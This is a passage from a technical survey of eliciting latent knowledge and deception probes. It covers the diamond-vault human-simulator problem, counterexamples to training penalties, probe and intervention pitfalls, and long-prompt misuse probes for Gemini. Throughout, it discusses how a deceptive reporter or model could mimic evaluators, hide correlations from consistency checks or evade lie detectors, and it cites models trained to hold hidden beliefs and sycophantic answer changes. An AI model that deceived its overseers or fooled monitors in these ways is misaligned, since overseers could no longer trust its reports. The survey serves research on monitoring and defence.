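| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that fools everyone | No | Yes |

People can supply correct labels only for the first two cases, where the reporters agree. If a few mislabelled examples of the third case get into the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistakes.

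More careful labelling catches more of a reporter's failures, but not all of them. For example, someone could tamper with the camera on purpose and label the result, which would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent. It would then fail only on tricks that exploit something no person understands, which nobody can label.

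*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a method that has no preference between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. This second result follows almost immediately because both agents earn the same score, and it doesn't show how likely the simulator is. It also doesn't rule out avoiding the simulator by preferring an agent for its internal structure.

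### Five penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tried to find such a preference. They added a penalty to the reporter's training loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the answers} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}.$$

Both reporters have the same loss on the answers, so the penalty determines which one training produces. The researchers wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they rejected a penalty if they could describe one plausible predictor for which it would fail.

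*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first compares the human simulator and the translator by complexity, and argues that the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, so the translator may be simpler when the predictor is small. But the dictionary can grow as the predictor gets larger and its concepts become less like ours, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model.

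Their worked example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks individual cells. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A simulator has to store only how the objects behave, which takes relatively less space as the patterns get larger. Preferring the shorter description would then favour the simulator.

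Penalising computation time may work better, but only if the training questions are hard enough. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through the human model, while the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But if a person could answer the training questions with fairly easy inferences, the simulator's running time doesn't grow with the size of the predictor, and the translator could take longer than that to look through a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables. Christiano and colleagues left this approach open because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make translation faster.

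The translator can also answer earlier than the simulator. It can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The researchers therefore considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads, as well as for its own. For a monitor, this would mean preferring probes on early layers.

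In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor has determined either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is can finish before the translator, but its answer is wrong if the thief steals the diamond.

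The fourth idea was to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A reporter that translates one predictor's beliefs gives gibberish on another, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. But the simulator can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they don't match a stored description. That description takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of a vast number of atoms under a few physical laws might be. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the penalty could succeed but left the question open because a real predictor would also need a complicated description of the world's starting state.

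The last penalty compares answers across many inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action gives the system a 49% chance of faking the video, which people would put at 1%, and a 1% chance of really stopping the thief. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. People would consider the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two answers were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in 0.49%, as independence predicts. The penalty could therefore detect the simulator by the negative correlation between its answers.

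A more complex simulator could search for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. The checks depend mainly on the human model, so passing them needn't become harder as the predictor grows. But Christiano and colleagues thought this argument was far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage. Christiano put the chance that the problem has any solution in the worst case at about 50%.

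A method for probing real language models has a similar weakness. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, on pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. If $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to a statement being true, the loss for each pair is

$$\left[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that assigns every statement a probability of one half. A probe that tracks truth perfectly has zero loss, but so does one that tracks any other yes-or-no property that flips when the statement is negated, such as whether a labeller would believe it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this loss and shows that, in practice, such methods pick out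 whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

### Activations as random numbers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new approaches and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that rewards reporters for responding to the predictor's internal state. For example, the video might look the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases but the translator doesn't, so a reward for varied answers should favour the translator.

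But a simulator can earn this reward by using the activations as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 10%. The simulator scrambles the activations into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "stolen" if the number is below 0.1. For two cases with the same video, its answers will differ about 18% of the time, since $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Its answers depend on the activations but carry no information about the diamond beyond what the video shows. Likewise, a deception probe that gives different scores to two models that produced the same text may not have detected a difference in what they believe.

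Sam Marks, whose experiments on exclusive-or features appear above, won a prize for a different test, which penalizes sudden jumps in a detector's answers. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the recording. At that point the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the vault. The penalty would catch this if similar events always produced similar activations. But if a predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, adding the word "not" can greatly change what the activations represent while barely changing the activations themselves.

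Some researchers still pursue another idea from the contest, which is to train on several levels of oversight and extrapolate to a perfect overseer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does this by telling a language model during training how reliable its evaluator is. The Alignment Research Center had objected that a model might learn how labels of each quality are produced, and then behave badly when asked for a quality that no real process could produce.

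### How a linear probe can read the wrong thing

The predictors in these counterexamples are hypothetical, but the problem can arise with an ordinary linear probe. Let $t$ be 1 if a claim is true and $b$ be 1 if a labeller would believe it. Suppose a model stores $t$ as a vector of length 1 and $b$ as a perpendicular vector of length $s$. Nothing in the training data fools the labellers, so $t = b$ throughout. As with exclusive-or features, a standard probe weights the two vectors in proportion to their lengths, which gives the score

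$$t + s^2 b,$$

apart from a constant and an overall scale. In training, false claims score 0 and true ones score $1+s^2$, so the natural threshold is halfway between them. A falsehood that would fool the labeller has $t=0$ and $b=1$, and scores $s^2$. This is above the threshold exactly when $s > 1$. The probe therefore follows the truth if the model stores truth more prominently, and follows the labeller if it doesn't.

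Now suppose that the model has no direction for $t$, but stores two facts whose exclusive-or is $t$. A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or, so restricting the probe to linear functions excludes the correct detector. The probe reads $b$ instead, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong about every falsehood that would fool a labeller. A network with two hidden units could compute $t$, although training might well lead it to $b$ too, since $b$ is easier to read.

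Limiting a probe's capacity therefore makes it less likely to compute the answer itself, but doesn't determine which stored feature it reads. Controls for memorisation wouldn't reveal that the probe reads $b$, just as they wouldn't reveal that a probe had learned the phrasing of malicious prompts. For deception, $b$ might be whether a careful reader would call the reply a lie. Some researchers therefore train probes on falsehoods visible in the context and test them on hidden ones.

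### Whether present models are this hard to translate

Most language models learn largely from human writing, so their concepts may be close enough to ours that translation is simple. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained linear probes on the easiest questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest ones with Bob.

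The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the correct answers, whereas a probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have followed Bob's errors. Probes trained on Bob's labels reached 0.53 and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. The choice of layer mattered, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. These results are good evidence that a simple probe can read knowledge that a model's output contradicts. However, the models had learned most of this knowledge before the researchers taught them Bob's errors, and that teaching was mostly light fine-tuning. A model trained from the start to tell people what they want to hear might be harder to read.

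*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found something similar in a model that hadn't been taught to make errors. When the model's answer was wrong, simple probes could often still recover the first digit of the correct sum. The probes could recover the numbers being added from earlier layers but the sum only from deeper ones, which suggests that they weren't doing the addition themselves.

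For a lie detector, it matters more whether a probe follows truth or belief when the two differ. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers. The probes' scores could diverge from correctness, but they predicted whether the model would later take its answer back, as expected if the probes read the model's belief.

Models also seem to represent what other people would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models that play characters from the past. Its truth probe is nearly orthogonal to a probe that separates falsehoods people of the period believed from falsehoods they didn't. A linear probe could therefore learn either direction, depending on its training data. The paper also cautions that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

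Some truths may have no simple direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes could fall to chance accuracy on claims that required counting through a list of more than two items, even when the items came from a familiar subject. This resembles the case in which $t$ has no direction, although the model may have miscounted.

Asking the model may also be enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its responses and uses that belief to predict its other responses. For the best models, asking directly for the probability just once gave over 90% of that predictive performance. These models can evidently put much of what they represent into words, but this doesn't show they would do so if training had rewarded them for saying something else.

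Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a case closer to the human simulator. On Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. They then asked the model science questions and selected cases where it abandoned its original answer to agree with a user claiming to be an expert. On these replies, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55. The model may sometimes have been persuaded, in which case its new answer wasn't a lie.

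They also told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a user would expect false statements, and counted the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked whether statements were true would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The truth probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

A single linear probe trained on all these datasets together did well on every one, so a suitable direction existed and the probes trained on narrower data had missed it. To find it, Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of the model giving in to the user, which they could get by asking the same question without the user's opinion. An operator has no similar way to get labelled examples of lies that nobody knows how to recognise.

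## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can match its labels by reading any of several stored features, and collecting more labels of the same kind may never show which one it reads. Researchers therefore also change the model's activations while it processes text and observe the effect on its output. If changing what the probe reads changes the output in the expected way, the model held something there that its later layers respond to. But researchers have to choose how to change the activations, and this choice can bring back the problem of capacity.

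### Decodable, represented and used

A property is decodable if a probe from a stated family predicts it on new inputs. It is represented if the model has itself produced a state that stands for it, and not just the information from which a probe could compute it. It is used if the model's behaviour depends on that state. In the two-bit example, a small network can decode the mismatch between the document and the reply, but the model doesn't represent the mismatch and so can't use it.

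Even a linear probe can decode information the model doesn't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model chose a wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

A model can also use a property in different layers from those where a probe reads it best. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tracks a model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. Probes read this estimate best at layer 8, where changing it had no effect on the model's behaviour. Changing it began to affect behaviour near layer 36, but probes could decode little from the layers where it did. These results come from one model and 28 base conversations, but they are a reason not to choose a layer by probe accuracy and assume that the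 model uses the property there.

### Erasing, steering and swapping

In all three common interventions, the model runs normally up to a chosen layer, the researcher edits the activation $h$, and the remaining layers process the edited version. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace under test.

| Intervention | What the researcher supplies | Edited activation | What the researcher measures |
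| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | A prompt and the directions to delete | $h - UU^\top h$ | How much worse the model does its task |
| Steering | A prompt, a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha v$ | Whether the output shifts as expected |
| Interchange | A base prompt, a source prompt and a subspace | $h_b + UU^\top(h_s - h_b)$ | Whether the output is the one a proposed algorithm predicts |

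Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model uses its stored record of a file's existence. In the base prompt, a document states that report.txt exists, and in the source prompt, another document states that budget.csv doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies one component of the source activation into the base run, and then continues that run. If the model's output is now that report.txt doesn't exist, the component carried information about whether the file exists, but not the file's name. Interchange accuracy is the share of such prompt pairs for which the output matches the one predicted if the component carries only that information.

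*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes linear probes that predict which of two tasks a model will choose. Steering Gemma-3-27B by adding the probe's direction to its activations controlled its choices. A probe trained on the default assistant also predicted and steered the choices of very different personas. This is good evidence that something along the direction affects the model's choices, though adding the direction artificially can have effects that ordinary variation along it doesn't.

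The result can also depend on which behaviour the researcher measures. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models as the models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions affected the models' self-reports and their behaviour. A direction that controls whether a model admits to deceiving may therefore have little effect on whether it deceives.

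### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

Erasure is often the easiest test to run after training a probe. The researcher deletes the probe's direction and checks whether the model's accuracy falls much, to judge whether the model needed the property. *Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang of the University of Trento, shows that this judgment can be wrong whether or not accuracy falls, because the property can remain in the model's activations after the deletion.

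Suppose a model writes a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one trained on the edited activations reads the second copy perfectly. The model then fails if its later layers read the first copy, and performs as well as before if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model could do the task without $y$.

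Jiang tested this on small transformers and four other kinds of sequence model. The models had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, compose permutations of three objects, or count how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. The deletion could lower a model's accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, but by at most 4.9% on the other two. The effect on the models therefore varied greatly, while the property remained just as readable.

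A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, deletes that probe's direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or a fixed budget runs out. Jiang then deleted all these directions from the running model and reported the share of its above-chance accuracy that it lost:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}.$$

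On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and model type. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. For two pretrained models fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, the drops were 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. Results varied widely between training runs, and in most runs of the pretrained models, a probe could still recover some information when the budget ran out.

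On the bracket task, the procedure used its full budget of 100 out of 128 directions. The random control matters here because deleting 100 random directions also did serious damage, with drops of 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison is clearer for the transformer at 32 directions, where deleting the procedure's directions caused a drop of 0.83 and deleting random ones caused a drop of 0.04.

These results show that deleting a single direction is a poor test of whether a model needs a property. They are weaker evidence on whether models use the properties that safety probes detect. In Jiang's tasks, the model had to output the probed property as its answer, so a large drop was to be expected, whereas a deception probe detects something that nobody asked the model to report. The method also removes only what linear probes can read. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced new probes to chance accuracy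 but left the model's performance intact, perhaps because the property remained in a non-linear form.

A probe's direction can also mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the two kinds with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper ranks these features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's answer far more often than deleting the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight.

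### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

In a test on role-playing models, a truth probe's readings followed the models' answers, but what it read did little to determine them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a LessWrong post, Ghosh (2026) told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

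The persona seems to change the model's answers mostly by some route other than changing what the model represents as true. If it worked by changing those representations, removing the truth directions should undo most of the effect, but removing them reduced it by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

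Jiang's results suggest checking this conclusion by testing whether a new probe can still read truth from the edited activations. If it can, the models may have kept using a copy that the deletion missed. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and the experiment covers only linear probes. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a high correlation between a truth probe and a model's answers as evidence that the answers depend on what the probe reads.

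### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interchange looks like a stronger test, because the researcher has to predict the output for every pair of prompts. It is the basis of causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changes to its activations have the same effects as corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. But a variable may not occupy its own neurons or even its own direction. The researcher therefore trains an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that rearranges the activation into new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable. With $\varphi_V$ for the reserved coordinates and $\varphi_R$ for the rest, the swap is

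$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\left(\varphi_V(h_s),\, \varphi_R(h_b)\right).$$

The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts $\varphi$ to make the outputs after each swap match the algorithm's.

Most researchers use a linear $\varphi$. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without it. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, a perfect alignment map exists if five assumptions hold:

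- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own.
- The network already solves the task.

The first four assumptions are mild for a language model. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and insert an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The fifth assumption covers cases with no swap, where $\varphi^{-1}$ undoes $\varphi$ and the network has to produce the correct answer on its own.

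Suppose the two-bit model's task is to say whether the file exists, so its later layers read $a$ (what the document says) and ignore $b$ (what the reply said). A researcher proposes that the model instead works out whether $a$ and $b$ differ, then repeats the reply's claim, reversing it if they do. This algorithm always gives the right answer, so the researcher can't rule it out from the model's ordinary outputs.

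To test it, the researcher uses the map $\varphi(a,b) = (m,b)$, where $m$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise. The map is invertible because $m$ and $b$ together determine $a$. Let the base have $a=1, b=1$ and the source have $a=1, b=0$. Copying the source's $m$ into the base gives $(m,b) = (1,1)$, which $\varphi^{-1}$ maps to $a=0, b=1$. The model reads $a$ and outputs that the file doesn't exist. The proposed algorithm gives the same output because it reverses the reply's claim.

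The outputs agree for all 16 pairs of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100%, even though the model never compares the document with the reply. The map makes that comparison, which a linear map couldn't do because the value of $a$ needed after the swap is the exclusive-or of the source's $a$, the source's $b$ and the base's $b$.

Sutter and Minder's team also trained such maps. In their name-completion task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. On Pythia models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though the models couldn't do the task. The theorem's fifth assumption was therefore not necessary here.

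For the largest model, the researchers tested maps of different sizes at different stages of the model's training. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own more closely than the larger maps' did.

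The choice of map can also change where a variable appears to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer in a usable form there. With non-linear maps, the difference between the layers disappeared.

### The capacity problem inside causal tests

An alignment map learns from labelled examples, as a probe does, but the algorithm supplies the labels and the map's edits pass through the rest of the network. If the map is expressive enough, it can perform computation that the researcher then credits to the model. Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel and note that researchers debating probe complexity never agreed on how to choose a probe.

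Their advice is to decide case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that the features of interest are linear should use linear maps, and anyone else has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. This is reasonable, but a test that assumes linearity can't also provide evidence for it. Usable information has a similar limitation, since the reasons for choosing a probe family also have to come from outside the theory.

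*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some outside support for linear maps. It reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable in a non-linear representation. But researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which would miss such a representation.

The experiments also suggest two checks that are more useful than a general rule of preferring linear maps. One is to compare the trained model with an untrained copy at each map size, since a gap that appears only for small maps is evidence that training produced something a simple map can find. The other is to test on unfamiliar material. The non-linear maps for the name-completion task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test sentences contained different names, so an ordinary held-out test set wasn't enough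 to reveal the problem.

A linear map can still give a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. No later layer reads the neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then consider the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

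Suppose the neuron is $-1$ for a man and $+1$ for a woman, and another direction controls the verb, with $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ giving "is" and $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ giving "are". The two coordinates are then $(-1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ for "the man next to the counter" and $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ for "the woman next to the counter". An alignment map can pick out the diagonal between the neuron's axis and the verb direction. Swapping that component from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$, and the model continues with "are". Swapping it from the man's sentence into the woman's gives "is". Whenever the two subjects differ in gender, the output matches the false hypothesis.

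The swap succeeds because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A deception experiment could go wrong in the same way if one direction separated deceptive transcripts from honest ones and another caused the model to output a confession. In the imagined model, changing the neuron alone would reveal the problem, but in a real one nobody knows in advance how to split the direction into its parts.

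### Predicting activations from properties

An encoding probe avoids choosing an intervention by running the usual regression backwards. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predicted a model's activations from a list of known properties and measured the share of variance that the prediction missed:

$$\text{UV} = \frac{\text{squared error of the prediction}}{\text{total variance of the activations}} = 1 - R^2.$$

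They then dropped one set of properties, refitted the regression, and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. The increase measures what that set contributes beyond all the others.

A property can be decodable and still contribute almost nothing to the activations. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, ordinary probes could decode speech sounds from the top layers fairly well. But dropping the phonetic properties from the regression barely changed the unexplained variance, while dropping the speaker's identity raised it almost to 1. In BERT, dropping grammatical properties raised the unexplained variance even when the regression still had a vector for each word. This partly answers the old worry that probes for grammar only recognise words.

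Encoding probes can also tell apart two models in the two-bit example that a two-unit network can't. Suppose the listed properties are $a$, $b$ and whether they differ, and the researcher drops the last one.

| What the model stores | Unexplained variance with all three | After dropping the mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, $b$ and the mismatch | 0 | 1/3 |
| $a$, $b$ and the product $ab$ | 0 | 1/11 |

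The mismatch explains no additional variance in the model that never computes it and a third of the variance in the model that does. But it also appears to contribute in the model that stores the product $ab$. Adding $ab$ to the list of properties leaves no increase in any of the three models, because $a$, $b$ and $ab$ together determine the mismatch linearly. The result therefore depends on which properties the researcher thought to include. For deception, the list would have to cover everything that tends to accompany a lie, such as the topic and the instructions.

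Shen and colleagues stress that the method is observational. The share of variance a feature accounts for is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's behaviour. A deception feature might account for a thousandth of the variance in a model's activations and still determine what the model says, while a feature that accounts for a third may have no effect.

### Whether a monitor needs a causal feature

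A monitor doesn't have to explain its alarms, so it could work by detecting a side effect. Suppose that when a model lies about a test log, its activations also encode the contradiction between its reply and the log, but no later layer uses this information. A probe that detects the contradiction could still catch every such lie. Likewise, if a model stores a property twice, a probe on the unused copy raises the same alarms as one on the copy that drives behaviour.

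Evidence that the model uses what a probe reads becomes valuable when conditions change. If a model can't deceive without a certain feature, a probe that reads the feature reliably will catch every deception. The probe will also raise no false alarms if the feature always produces deception. Erasing the feature gives evidence about the first condition, and steering with it gives evidence about the second. Neither guarantee applies if the probe reads a side effect that the model doesn't use, because further training could remove it without changing the model's behaviour. Even when the model does use the feature, the guarantees may not extend beyond the cases tested, since a model that needs the feature for the lies in one experiment may tell other lies without it.

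Cooney and colleagues used two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities to detect lies from 31 open-weight models, which they had induced to lie with prompts. All three detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Their performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers had verified in the models' written reasoning. The signals they had detected in the prompted lies were therefore not reliable signs of lying in general. Even a probe that had found a feature the models used for the prompted lies might have failed on the trained models, which may lie by a different mechanism.

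A side effect can therefore satisfy the weak hope for lie detectors if it still predicts lies unlike those in training. The strong hope requires more, because what a probe reads can track a model's answers while having little effect on them, as in Ghosh's experiment.

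## What larger probes gain in practice

A monitor can work without reading a feature that drives the model's behaviour, so much recent research on probes just compares how accurately different designs raise alarms. Larger probes have clearly helped misuse filters that must read long inputs. In deception detection, their advantage varies from model to model and can disappear when the training data covers only one kind of lie.

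### Ways to enlarge a probe

Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be a model's activations at one layer for the $n$ tokens of a transcript, and let $y_j$ be the output of a small neural network applied to $x_j$. Each design below extends a linear probe on a single activation.

| Probe | Score | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network on one token | $\text{MLP}(x_n)$ | Capacity |
| Mean-pooled linear | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^\top x_j$ | Span |
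| Mean-pooled neural network | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \text{MLP}(x_j)$ | Span, and capacity within each token |
| Attention | $\sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{hj}\, v_h^\top y_j$, with $\alpha_{hj} = e^{q_h^\top y_j} / \sum_k e^{q_h^\top y_k}$ | Both |
| MultiMax | $\sum_h \max_j v_h^\top y_j$ | Both |
| Rolling window | The highest attention-weighted average of $v^\top y_j$ over any ten tokens in a row | Both |
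| Covariance pooling | A readout of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (L^\top x_j)(R^\top x_j)^\top$ | Both |
| Axial | A small transformer over tokens and layers | Both |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, presents attention probes as an alternative to averaging all tokens equally or relying on the last one. In each attention head $h$, the vector $q_h$ determines how much a token counts and $v_h$ determines what it contributes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put a small network before the attention step. They also introduced the attention-weighted rolling window and MultiMax, which keeps only the highest-scoring token in each head.

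Covariance pooling, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, can distinguish some transcripts that a mean-pooled linear probe can't. Suppose a transcript has two tokens and the model tracks two features. If both features are active at the first token and neither at the second, each feature averages 1/2, and so does their product. If one feature is active at the first token and the other at the second, each feature still averages 1/2, but their product averages 0. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) tested the method on DNA models, where it improved $R^2$ by 52.9% over mean pooling on one prediction task.

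Hollinsworth and colleagues' EFC probe adapts this design to language models. It compresses the activations from the six layers it reads to 64 numbers per token, then computes their averages and covariance. Their axial probe compresses each activation to 256 numbers and passes the grid of tokens and layers through four attention blocks.

These designs differ in whether they can compare facts stored at different tokens. Take the two-bit example, with $a$ stored at one token and $b$ at another. A probe that scores each token separately and adds up the results can only compute $A(a) + B(b)$ for some functions $A$ and $B$. Changing $a$ then shifts the score by the same amount whatever $b$ is, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, as it was for a linear probe. This applies to a mean-pooled neural network of any size, and to Goodfire's covariance pooling with a linear readout. A MultiMax probe needs only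 two heads to succeed:

$$\max(a, b) + \max(1-a,\, 1-b) = 1 + |a-b|.$$

The axial probe can also make the comparison. EFC can too, because subtracting the average before computing the covariance introduces a product of two averages. When one of these three probes detects a contradiction between distant parts of a transcript, the probe itself may have made the comparison.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

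Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But users can send Gemini prompts of a million tokens, and the long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

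Averaging token scores fails when a harmful request is a small part of a very long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 100 tokens that each score +10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is +0.1, which triggers an alarm set at a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because longer prompts are more likely to trigger false alarms. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a spurious high score, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. A rolling window is a compromise because it requires high scores across several neighbouring tokens.

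The measured errors follow this pattern. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-pooled linear | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
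| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The attention probe had enough capacity for long prompts, since it did well once its training data included them. The rolling window added a way of combining tokens that still worked at lengths absent from the probe's training data. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, tried about 2,500 designs and also produced probes resembling MultiMax.

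Kramár and colleagues state in places that their probes outperform the language models, but in their main results the rolling-window probe does slightly worse than Flash and Pro. The error bars are wide enough that it is fair to call the probe comparable to these models, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

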